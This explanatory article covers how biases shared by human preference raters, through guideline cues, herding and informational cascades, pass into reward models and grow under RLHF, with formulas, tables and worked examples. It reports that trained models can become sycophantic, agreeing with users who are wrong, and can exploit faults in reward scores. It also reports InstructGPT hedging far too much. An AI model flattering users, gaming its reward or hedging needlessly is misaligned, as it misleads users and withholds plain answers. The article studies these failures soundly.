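# How Biases in Human Preference Raters Are Amplified When AI Models Are Trained on Their Feedback

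## How raters' judgements train a model, and what counts as bias

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of an AI model's answers to shape its behaviour. A chatbot begins as a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. This training produces fluent writing, but it does not favour helpful replies over useless or harmful ones, and nobody has found a formula for a good answer that a computer could apply. Developers therefore show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to write more answers like the ones people chose. These people are called raters (many papers call them annotators or labellers), and the record of one such choice is called a preference label.

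Raters' labels reflect both the answers and the conditions under which the raters judged them, such as a phrase in the guidelines, the layout of the screen or a remark by a colleague. When those conditions shift many raters' judgements in the same direction, the model can learn that shift, and training can amplify it.

Developers of leading models still buy such judgements. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do for the company. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for the later training of its Gemini models, as does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Many teams now have AI models compare answers too, and Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

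### The pipeline, step by step

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole process for InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. The paper is old for the field, but it remains a useful guide because developers have since published little about how they collect labels.

The researchers wrote instructions for each labelling task and hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI. A screening test compared, among other things, each candidate's rankings with the researchers' own. The contractors first wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate them. This trained model was the base policy. A policy is the model that writes the answers, and the base policy is that model before a given round of preference training.

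For each prompt, a rater then ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so some 33,000 prompts gave roughly ten times as many pairs. Some developers collect several judgements of each pair and combine them by majority or by share of votes. OpenAI mostly paid for one judgement per comparison to save money, so in practice the reward model combined the judgements. The reward model is a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Training adjusts it until its scores predict which answer in a pair raters preferred.

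After that, the process needed no new labels. The policy wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the policy towards answers with higher scores. A penalty that grew as the policy moved away from the base policy limited how far the policy could exploit mistakes in the scores. A weak penalty means strong optimisation pressure, or a hard push towards whatever scores well. Developers can also apply pressure without retraining the policy by using best-of-N, in which they draw N answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest.

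The last step is to repeat the process. Raters compare answers from the new policy, their labels train a new reward model, and that reward model trains a newer policy. For InstructGPT, most comparisons involved answers from the imitating models. Lambert describes a more continuous process in which the buyer and vendor of the labels agree on detailed instructions, labels arrive in weekly batches, and raters preferably judge answers from a recent version of the model being trained. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

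Raters often record how strong a preference is, on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. A weak preference then counts as much as a strong one, which matters a good deal when the bias is slight.

### From choices to scores

Reward models usually rest on an assumption from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a score *r* and holds that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

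$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, raters should choose A 50% of the time. If A scores one point higher, they should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training finds the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely. If raters chose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted lead is about one point, because the lead equals the log-odds of the choice, here ln(73/27). Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten to every score leaves every prediction the same.

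Real preferences do not fit a single scale well. They can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and they change with how a question is framed, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8*. The reward model still gives each answer one number. Because the raters' choices do not record their reasons, that number reflects everything that influenced them, including accuracy, tone, length and any effect of the framing.

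### An invented example

Suppose that raters compare pairs of answers to factual questions. The answers in each pair are equally accurate and useful, but only one admits uncertainty. Raters choose the hedged answer in 50% of pairs. Somebody then adds a line to the guidelines that praises answers for admitting uncertainty, and the figure rises to 55%. Raters need to follow the new line in only 10 of every 100 pairs to produce this rise. In the other 90 they still choose at random, which adds 45 hedged answers to those 10.

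Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55% preference for the hedged answer corresponds to a lead of ln(55/45), or 0.20 points. The effect of that lead on the trained model depends on the optimisation pressure and on how often the base policy already hedges.

The example assumes that raters must choose one answer. The InstructGPT rating screen encouraged ties, and the researchers dropped tied pairs before they trained the reward model. If the 90 indifferent choices became ties, only the ten pairs decided by the guideline would remain, and the hedged answer would win all ten. Allowing ties and then dropping them would keep arbitrary choices out of the data, but it could also make the guideline's small effect look like a unanimous preference.

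Something close to the example may have happened at OpenAI. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about the limits of one's knowledge, and the finished models sometimes hedged far too much. When asked what happens if somebody fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected that raters tended to favour hedging and that the reward model learned this preference. The case makes that mechanism plausible but doesn't establish it, because they reported no comparison with labels gathered without the instruction and chose the pumpkin prompt by hand to illustrate the fault.

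### Random error and shared bias

Raters often disagree. Those who labelled the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in taste, and some is random error caused by misreading, fatigue or misclicks. Random errors differ from rater to rater, so they favour no particular answer and cancel out over many labels, but they do weaken the signal. If a fifth of the labels in the earlier 73% case were chosen at random, A would still be ahead, but it would win about 68% of the time and its fitted lead would shrink from one point to about 0.8.

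A shared bias is a tilt that many raters have in the same direction, and collecting more labels doesn't remove it. In the invented example, 100 pairs would barely reveal the effect of the guideline, because chance typically moves such a count by about five either way. With 10,000 pairs labelled under the same guidelines, chance moves the share by only about half a percentage point, so a 55% share is clearly not due to chance. Those labels give a reward model as much statistical support for the tilt as for a real difference in quality of the same size.

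High agreement among raters does not rule out bias, since a cue that everybody follows makes raters agree more. Testing a reward model on new raters does not rule it out either. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell from 72.4% on the raters whose labels the model had learned from to 69.6% on the others. This is decent evidence that the model had not merely memorised individual raters' quirks, but the test could not have detected a bias shared by all five groups.

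Two kinds of influence can bias raters in the same direction. An instruction cue is a feature of the guidelines, the question or the screen that shifts labels, such as the added line about uncertainty. The presence or absence of a tie button can also be an instruction cue. A social signal is any information a rater gets about what other raters or supervisors think of an item. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it listed direct feedback on specific examples and informal conversations among the influences on its labels. The researchers also answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, where one reply could reach many people. Herding occurs when a rater's judgement moves towards what they can see others have chosen.

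### Inheriting a bias, amplifying it, and drift

A reward model inherits a bias when its scores reproduce the tilt in the labels, as with the 0.20 points for hedging. Training amplifies a bias when the tilt in the labels makes the trained policy show a tendency more strongly than the base policy did. If the base policy hedges in 30% of its answers and the trained policy in 45%, and the tilt in the labels caused the increase, training has amplified hedging. The 45% can't be compared with the raters' 55% to tell whether the bias shrank, because the 45% is a share of the answers that the policy writes and the 55% is a share of choices between two finished answers.

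In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make the same comparison for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They take prompts that signal a false belief, define a policy's sycophancy as the average degree to which its answers endorse that belief, and ask whether it is higher after training than in the base policy. In their analysis, optimisation only enlarges a bias already in the reward, and when the reward is learned from human feedback, that bias comes from the labels.

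Drift is change in labels or model behaviour that builds up over successive rounds of labelling and training. If the first round leaves the policy hedging more, raters in the second round meet more hedged answers and may come to treat hedging as normal, in which case their new labels push the policy further. They may equally tire of it and push back. The loop in the pipeline makes drift possible but does not fix its direction. (Shapira and colleagues use "behavioral drift" more broadly, for the shift that training produces relative to the base policy.)

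### When an instruction effect is a bias

Whether the rise from 50% to 55% is a bias depends on what the developer wanted the raters' answers for. The fact that an instruction caused it isn't enough to make it a bias, because guidelines are meant to change what raters choose. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that developers give raters. Developers generally don't say which one they have in mind.

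In the first role, extension, raters stand in for the designers. They judge as the designers would if the designers had time to look at every case, and a designer who disagrees with a label is free to overrule it. In the second, evidence, raters supply independent information, either about a matter of fact (is the stated dose of this medicine correct?) or about what a community thinks (would most people find this joke offensive?). In the third, authority, raters have some right to settle the question because of whom they represent, rather as a jury or a small legislature does. Coyne draws practical consequences from each role:

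| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers' labels, or among raters | A single verdict usually suffices |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement among raters | A single verdict usually suffices |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people with a good sense of those views | Neither kind of agreement | Keep the share of votes on each side |
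| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither kind of agreement | A moral question, with majority rule as one starting point |

Under extension, the added line about uncertainty is harmless only if the raters apply it as the designers intended. The designers wanted more admissions of doubt, but they may not have intended every effect of the instruction. They could check by judging the same pairs themselves. If they also choose the hedged answer 55% of the time, the raters have extended their judgement faithfully. If they split evenly, or prefer the plain answer whenever the facts are clear, the raters have taken the line further than the designers meant, and the shift is an error by the designers' own standard. The InstructGPT researchers seem to have been in this position, since they asked for humility and then counted excessive hedging among the models' mistakes. Even labels that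 match the designers' wishes exactly could produce a policy they don't want, because a designer can approve of a mild preference for hedging and still object to a model that hedges in nearly every answer.

The same line distorts the result if the raters' job is to give evidence. The example stipulates that the two answers are equally accurate and useful, so raters who report on accuracy and usefulness should come out at 50%, and the extra five points measure the effect of the guideline. The guideline also makes the labels less independent. If a hundred raters reach the same view separately, their agreement is strong evidence for it, but it is weaker evidence if they all read that view in the guidelines first, because much of the agreement then comes from one source. The line also distorts the result if the developer wants to learn what the public likes, since the labels then record what people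 choose after being told what to value. This argument depends heavily on the two answers being equally accurate and useful. If the hedged answers were in fact more accurate, a reminder to look for justified doubt could make the raters' reports more reliable, and the shift would be an improvement.

Under authority, the line praising hedged answers undermines the raters' standing to decide. It doesn't make their judgements less accurate, because no outside standard determines which answer should win. Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension flatly inconsistent, because designers cannot coach the public towards a verdict and then present it as the public's own. Designers may still choose the question and the rules for counting votes, so it seems they could explain what a hedged answer is, but not praise hedging.

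One role can also include another. The designers may want answers to express exactly as much doubt as the facts warrant. Raters who apply that wish then have to get the facts right, and the developer can no longer defend the five extra points by saying that the guidelines asked for them.

This scheme is a philosophical argument and does not predict how raters respond to a sentence in their instructions, but it does provide a usable definition of bias. An instruction effect is a bias when it moves labels away from what the raters' role calls for. Applying this definition requires knowing the role, which is often difficult. Coyne places InstructGPT under extension, and this is supported by Ouyang and colleagues' statement that they are aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. Yet their instructions for the final evaluations asked raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful,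 truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to judge this by company policy, their own convictions or the standards of the community. If instructions praised uncertainty, one rater might take that as an order and another as a hint about which answers tend to be right. Both would choose the hedged answer, so their labels would look the same.

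## Mathematical models of raters who see each other's answers

A developer who doubts a single preference label can ask several people to judge the same pair and go with the majority. The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 supports this. If voters are each right more often than not and vote independently, their majority becomes more reliable as voters are added and approaches certainty. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority among five is right 84% of the time and the majority among 25 is right 98% of the time.

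Raters are independent when one rater's mistake does not make the next rater more likely to repeat it. Raters who see each other's answers are often not independent.

### What correlation costs

Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between two raters' labels on the same pair, over and above the agreement that the answers themselves would produce. At ρ = 0 the raters' errors are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 the second rater always repeats the first. If a single label has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent labels has variance *v/n*. When every two raters share the correlation ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. The labels are then worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

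$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.3, five raters are worth about 2.3 independent raters, ten are worth 2.7, and a hundred just under 3.3. Adding more raters can't raise this above 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here.

*The Effective Sample Size and an Alternative Small-Sample Degrees-of-Freedom Method* (Faes, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2009) derives this formula for medical data and shows that it also holds for yes/no outcomes. The ceiling depends on all pairs of raters having the same correlation. If ρ is 0.5 for every pair, a hundred measurements are worth about two independent ones, but if the correlation halves with each step along a sequence, they are worth 34. Raters who all read the same chat room are probably closer to the first case, and raters who each see only the previous person's answer are probably closer to the second.

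Raters' errors can also be correlated when the raters have no contact. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. No model saw another's answer, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the same formula to ten AI judges of preference pairs and got 3.5 independent votes.

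The effective number measures how much an average scatters, not how accurate it is. Three of the strongest models that Hossain and colleagues tested counted as only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority was right 93% of the time because each model was very accurate. The formula also leaves out shared bias that acts on each rater separately. If the guideline praising hedged answers shifts every rater by the same five points and they then judge alone, ρ is still zero, and the formula counts a thousand such raters as a thousand independent ones.

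### Cascades: when copying is the sensible thing to do

A rater who is neither lazy nor eager to conform may still copy others, because their choices are evidence about which answer is better. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently model the consequences. An informational cascade begins when a person's best choice, given what earlier people did, no longer depends on that person's own information.

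*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey, explains the process with an example of three people, who could equally be raters. Suppose that two answers, A and B, are equally likely to be the more accurate one. Each rater forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time. Raters see earlier raters' choices but not their impressions.

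Ann goes first and chooses A, following her impression. Bob can infer her impression from her choice. If his own impression also favours A, he chooses A. If it favours B, the two impressions cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose he chooses A and Carol's impression favours B. She knows that Ann's impression favoured A and that Bob's probably did too, since he would have chosen A only half the time if his had favoured B. By Bayes' rule, Ann's and Bob's choices give A a 75% chance of being better. Carol's contrary impression lowers that to 57%, so she still chooses A.

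Dan comes next and sees three votes for A. He can work out that Carol would have chosen A whatever she thought, so he learns nothing from her vote and is in the same position she was. He chooses A too, as does everyone after him. Even a hundred unanimous votes would justify no more confidence in A than Ann's and Bob's two votes did.

In this set-up the first two raters start a cascade 79% of the time. If *q* is the accuracy of a private impression, the chance that the eventual cascade is correct is

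$$\frac{q(q+1)}{2(1-q+q^2)}$$

which comes to 75% for *q* = 0.7. Raters late in the queue do a little better than the 70% they would manage alone. The developer does much worse than with 25 independent raters, whose majority would be right 98% of the time.

Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on little information. In the 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, a public signal weaker than one person's private impression can be enough to make people use their own judgement again, however many have already conformed. A single announcement to raters could therefore end a long run of identical labels.

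Finer-grained labels help in principle. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their 2021 survey that cascades do not form if every small change in a person's belief produces a small change in their choice. Cascades can form when raters choose from a fixed set of buttons, and adding a button may make matters worse. Suppose that raters with 70% accuracy try to minimise the squared distance between their choice and the truth, with B at 0, A at 1 and a tie at one half. Choosing the answer they think is better gives an average squared distance of 0.3, and choosing the tie gives 0.25. The first rater therefore chooses the tie whatever their impression, so the next rater learns nothing from that choice.

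### A simpler model of copying

Few raters calculate as Carol does. Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2022), in *The Bandwagon Effect*, leave aside the reasons for copying and describe only its strength. Their subject is online ratings, where each user sees the average of earlier ratings before giving a thumbs up (*r* = 1) or a thumbs down (*r* = 0). The chance that the *n*th rating is positive is

$$P(r_n = 1) = \lambda_n\, p + (1-\lambda_n)\,\bar{p}_{n-1}$$

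Here *p* is the share of people who would approve if they didn't know anyone else's opinion, and the last term is the average of the earlier ratings. The weight λ (lambda) measures independence, from 0 for a person who only follows the earlier ratings to 1 for a person who ignores them. The first person has nobody to copy, so λ₁ = 1, and the model assumes that λ never rises as ratings accumulate.

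Suppose 60% of raters would choose answer A if they judged alone, and the second of two raters has λ = 0.5. If the first rater chose A, the second chooses A with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. If the first chose B, that probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3.

| First rater | Second rater | Judging alone | Second rater sees the first label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 36% | 48% |
| A | B | 24% | 12% |
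| B | A | 24% | 12% |
| B | B | 16% | 28% |

The second rater still chooses A 60% of the time overall (48% + 12%), so the expected share for A is unchanged, but agreement rises from 52% to 76%. The second label also adds less information than before. The correlation between the two labels is now 0.5, so by the formula above the pair is equivalent to 1.33 independent raters instead of two. Correcting for chance agreement does not reveal this problem, since Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that makes this correction, rises from 0 to 0.5.

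A developer who had only the right-hand column could not tell that anyone had copied. Independent raters would produce nearly the same figures if 95% of them favoured A on half of the items and 25% favoured it on the other half. Chatterjee, Mukhopadhyay and Bhattacharyya (2016), in *Consensus of Dependent Opinions*, point out that methods for combining crowd workers' labels generally assume independence. They suggest asking each worker twice, before and after showing them the others' answers, which would distinguish copying from differences between the items.

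### Right on average, but perhaps never right

The unchanged 60% follows from a general result. Knyazev and Oosterhuis prove that in their model every rating, and the average of any number of ratings, has an expected value of exactly *p*. The first rating has expected value *p*, and each later rating mixes *p* with a quantity whose expected value is also *p*, so its own expected value is *p*. The ratings are therefore unbiased in the statistical sense, although earlier papers had treated herding as a source of bias.

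An unbiased average can still be wrong on any particular item and stay wrong. If λ = 0 for everyone after the first person, all later ratings repeat the first. The average across many items is correct, but each item ends up at 0% or 100%. When raters copy less, the influence of the early ratings fades, but slowly. With *p* = 0.6 again and λ = 0.5 for everyone after the first person, the expected average after 100 ratings is 64.5% if the first person approved and 53.2% if they disapproved. If the raters were independent, the first person's choice would change this average by one percentage point.

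Whether the average ever reaches *p* depends on how quickly λ, the weight raters give their own views, shrinks. Knyazev and Oosterhuis show that the average never reaches *p* if the sum λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + … is finite. For example, if λₙ = 1/*n*, the second person gives their own view a weight of 1/2 and the hundredth gives theirs 1/100. The squares add up to about 1.64, so an error remains however many ratings are collected. Xie and Zhong had earlier shown that the average does converge to *p* if λ always stays above some fixed positive number. However, an infinite sum of squares does not guarantee convergence. With λₙ = 1/√*n*, the squares add up to infinity but the average still does not reach *p*, because a step in the proof sets a stricter requirement, that the sum of λₙ/*n* must also be infinite.

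Even when convergence is guaranteed, it can be too slow to be useful. In simulations with *p* = 0.4 and independent ratings, fewer than 300 samples were enough for 90% of runs to land within five points of the truth. When λ fell gradually from 1 to 0.6, it took more than 1,000 samples, and when λ fell to 0.1, a million were not enough. The researchers also tested mathematical corrections for herding, which helped considerably when herding was strong and λ was known, but most of that gain disappeared when they had to estimate λ from data.

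### What gives herding a direction

Nothing in these models favours one kind of answer over another. If a separate herd forms on each pair, some herds will by chance settle on the hedged answer and others on the plain one. Because a reward model learns from thousands of pairs, this would mostly add noise to its training data. The reward model would learn a preference for one kind of answer only if something pushed many herds the same way.

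A biased first rater can skew the labels that follow. Suppose a senior rater who always prefers hedging labels every pair first. The other raters have λ = 0.5, and 60% of them would choose the hedged answer if they labeled alone. The hedged answer's expected share is then 80% of the first five labels. It falls to 64.5% over the first hundred, but few developers buy that many labels for one pair.

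A supervisor whom all the raters keep consulting has a more lasting effect. If raters give their own view a weight of 0.8 and the supervisor's fixed preference for hedging a weight of 0.2, each chooses the hedged answer 68% of the time. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of that 68% more precise but does not reduce the supervisor's influence on it.

The supervisor need not know much more than the raters, either. In the cascade model, if the first rater is right 71% of the time and the rest 70%, the second defers to the first and so does everyone else. The group is then right 71% of the time, compared with 75% if all the raters were equally accurate. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such a first rater a fashion leader, and show that everyone from the third person on would be better off if the leader were slightly less accurate than the others. The 2021 survey mentions that judges of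 the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority to guard against this.

The third source of direction is an instruction cue that has already biased all the raters the same way, and the two kinds of model give different results for it. In Knyazev and Oosterhuis's model, a guideline that raises *p* from 50% to 55% raises the expected average to 55%, and herding doesn't change it further. In a cascade model, the bias can grow. Banerjee imagines 100 people who are choosing between two restaurants and all start out believing that A has a 51% chance of being better. Then 99 of them get private tips that favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first. The second person's tip cancels out the first person's choice, so the second person falls back on the initial belief and also picks A, and all 100 end up eating there.

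The same logic applies to Ann and her colleagues. Suppose that A is the hedged answer in every pair and is better in half of them, but the guidelines lead raters to think it has a 51% chance of being better. When they judge alone, this changes nobody's label, because each rater's own impression is right 70% of the time and outweighs such a small difference. When they judge in sequence, every tie goes to the hedged answer, and the group settles on it in 63% of pairs. The group is still right 75% of the time, but it wrongly chooses the hedged answer in 38% of the pairs where the plain answer is better, and wrongly chooses the plain answer in only 11% of the pairs where the hedged answer is better.

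The models differ because they assume that raters copy each other in different ways. In Knyazev and Oosterhuis's model, raters shift their ratings in proportion to the earlier average, while Carol sides completely with whichever answer is ahead. Experiments are needed to tell which is closer to how real raters behave.

### Where paid raters depart from the models

Cascade models assume that people want the right answer and benefit from finding it. Banerjee contrasts this with a 1990 model by Scharfstein and Stein, in which people herd because they benefit from convincing someone else, such as an employer, that they are right. Paid labelling looks closer to the Scharfstein and Stein model. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly for their agreement with the researchers' labels, and a rater who expects such checks has a reason to guess what the checker thinks, even when confident in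 a different answer. This kind of herding may also be harder to reverse than a cascade, since Bikhchandani and colleagues note that conformity enforced by sanctions grows firmer as more people conform.

The assumption that the first rater is uninfluenced also fails. That rater has usually read guidelines and worked examples before labelling anything, so *p* already includes any bias in them. Knyazev and Oosterhuis acknowledge other simplifications. The strength of copying may differ between people, and those who like an item may rate it earlier than those who don't, in which case the average is no longer unbiased. They also suggest that other people's ratings may change what a person really likes. If so, there may be no uninfluenced opinion to recover.

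The most serious mismatch with actual preference labeling is probably that these models have people judge the same item in turn, each seeing the earlier verdicts on it. OpenAI mostly bought a single label per comparison, so its raters would seldom have had an earlier verdict on the same pair to copy. But such raters can still pick up an opinion about a *kind* of answer from a reply in a shared chat room, for instance that careful answers hedge. They then carry that opinion from one pair to the next, which makes it a shared bias.

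## Mathematical models of how training enlarges a shared bias

If raters judge each pair believing that careful answers hedge, the reward model learns to give hedged answers higher scores. In the invented example, raters choose the hedged answer in 55% of otherwise equal pairs, so the reward model scores it 0.20 points higher. How much more the trained policy hedges depends on how optimisation turns that difference in score into behaviour.

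### The policy that optimisation aims for

The reinforcement-learning step favours high scores and penalises distance from the base policy. Developers usually measure that distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. For a prompt *x*, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

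The first term is the average score of the policy's answers *y*. The number β (beta) controls the penalty, which shrinks as β grows. This problem has an exact solution, and Shapira and colleagues build their analysis of sycophancy on it:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Each answer's probability under the base policy is multiplied by a weight, the exponential of β times its score. Dividing by *Z*, the average weight of the base policy's answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no other policy does better, solve this equation for *r* and put the result into the quantity being maximised, which becomes

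$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The first term is the same for every π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π_β.

This section follows Shapira and colleagues in defining β so that a larger value means more optimisation pressure. Many papers, including *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), instead multiply the penalty by β, so *r*/β appears in the exponent and a larger β means less pressure.

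### How a trait becomes more common

Let *g* be 1 for answers that have some trait, such as hedging, and 0 for the rest. The first theorem gives the change in the trait's frequency:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive if, among the base policy's answers, those with the trait have larger weights on average than those without it. The proof starts from the frequency of the trait after training, which is the base policy's average of *g* times the weight, divided by *Z*. Subtracting the original frequency leaves the covariance divided by *Z*.

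For a trait that is either present or absent, the result is easier to use as a statement about odds. If *m*₁ is the average weight of answers with the trait and *m*₀ the average weight of the others, training multiplies the odds of the trait by *m*₁/*m*₀. (Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty that would cancel this factor when it exceeds one.)

Suppose the base policy hedges in 30% of its answers (odds of 3 to 7) and hedging adds 0.20 points to any answer's score. At β = 1 the odds grow by a factor of 1.22, and hedging rises to about 34%. At β = 10 they grow by a factor of 7.4, and hedging rises to about 76%. These figures hold even if answers differ in quality, provided that quality varies in the same way among hedged and plain answers, because it then affects *m*₁ and *m*₀ equally.

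When β is small, the weight is approximately 1 + β*r*, and the change in frequency is approximately

$$\beta\,p\,(1-p)\,\times\,(\text{mean reward gap})$$

where *p* is the trait's frequency in the base policy. The mean reward gap is the average score of answers with the trait minus the average score of answers without it. In the example this approximation gives a rise of 4.2 percentage points at β = 1, close to the exact 4.4. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the covariance between trait and score is positive on average across prompts, there is some range of β, starting from zero, in which training makes the trait more common. The theorem does not say how wide that range is.

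Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. Let *U* be an answer's reward quantile, the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than it does. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\,U^{N-1}\right)$$

This result does not depend on an ideal optimiser, because it describes the selection procedure itself (ties aside). Selection depends only on how answers rank, so the size of the lead matters less directly. If only hedging affected the scores, best-of-4 would return a hedged answer whenever at least one of the four draws hedged, which happens 76% of the time, and a lead of 0.02 points would have the same effect as a lead of 0.20. If quality also varies normally within both kinds of answer, with a standard deviation of one point, best-of-4 raises hedging only to about 34% and best-of-100 to about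 41%, because quality mostly determines which answer ranks first.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

These results take the reward as given. Shapira and colleagues trace the mean reward gap back to the raters using *mixed pairs*, in which one answer has the trait and the other lacks it. For each mixed pair, they take the log-odds that raters choose the answer with the trait, then average these over pairs drawn from the base policy. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average, called the mixed-pair bias statistic, equals the mean reward gap. In the example, both are 0.20.

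When the choices do not fit Bradley-Terry, the theorem gives only a lower bound:

$$\text{mean reward gap}\;\geq\;B-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

*B* is the bias statistic, and ε (epsilon) is the average difference, across mixed pairs, between the raters' true choice probabilities and the reward model's predictions. All these probabilities must lie between δ (delta) and 1 − δ. When the bias is slight, the theorem guarantees a positive reward gap only if the predictions are very accurate. For example, if probabilities range from 10% to 90% and the statistic is 0.20, the average error must be less than 1.8 percentage points. With a larger error, the bias may still reach the reward, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers and circular preferences in which the statistic is +0.32 and the reward gap is −0.07.

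Much of this applies beyond sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove the covariance identity, the small-β result and the best-of-N formula for any bounded numerical property of an answer. They state the theorems about mixed pairs in terms of agreement with a user's false belief, but the proofs use only the division of answers into two groups. The theorems would therefore also hold for hedging, bullet points or apologies, as long as the base policy writes answers both with and without them.

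The reasons for expecting raters to favour sycophancy do not carry over so easily to hedging. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may like supportive answers or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who writes the prompt also labels the answers. They found that public reward models scored agreement higher on a sizeable minority of test prompts, but this is not evidence about hedging, and someone would have to examine the labels to see whether raters favour it.

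A bias can be amplified even if it affects only some of the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same mathematics to raters who work under distress. If distress affects 20% of the labels and shifts the preference in those labels by 15 percentage points, the overall preference moves by three points, from 50% to 53%. The reward gap is then 0.12, which at β = 10 would raise a trait from 30% of answers to 59%. They chose these values as an illustration and have no measurements of distressed preference raters.

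Some shared biases need no cue, such as raters' liking for familiar-sounding text, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined in *Verbalized Sampling*. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, they found that raters judged an answer more helpful when a language model without preference training gave its text a higher probability. If the reward includes α (alpha) times the logarithm of an answer's base probability, training raises that probability to the power 1 + αβ. With α = 0.5 and β = 10, two equally good jokes that the base policy tells in a ratio of 2 to 1 end up in a ratio of 64 to 1. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65 with two different language models. Those estimates use probability per token (a word or part of one), so they can't be used directly in the formula for whole answers, but they support the direction of the effect.

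### Several rounds

Suppose now that the developer trains for three rounds at β = 3 and measures the penalty in each round from the previous round's policy. Raters label new answers under the same guideline and again choose the hedged answer in 55% of mixed pairs. Each round multiplies the odds of hedging by 1.83:

| | Hedged answers |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 30% |
| After round 1 | 44% |
| After round 2 | 59% |
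| After round 3 | 72% |

If the reward stays fixed and each round is optimised exactly, *K* rounds are equivalent to one round with *K* times the pressure, so the three rounds above match a single round at β = 9. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves this for rewards that a computer can check, and the algebra is the same for a learned reward.

The model does not cap hedging at the raters' 55%, so further rounds would push the policy towards hedging all the time. If the raters lost their preference for hedging and split evenly in the third round, hedging would remain at 59%.

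If the developer instead measures the penalty from the original base policy in every round, hedging stays at 44% after each round, because the exact solution depends on the policy from which the penalty is measured, which is the same every time. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes the same choice between a fixed reference, which keeps the model near its starting point, and an updated one, which lets small moves accumulate.

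Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated training with small language models. A larger reward model stood in for the raters and labelled fresh answers in each of four rounds. Over the rounds, the learned reward came closer to the larger model's scores. The best results came from restarting from the original policy each round and training the reward model on all the labels collected so far. Policies that continued from the previous round struggled to recover if they had exploited faults in an early reward model.

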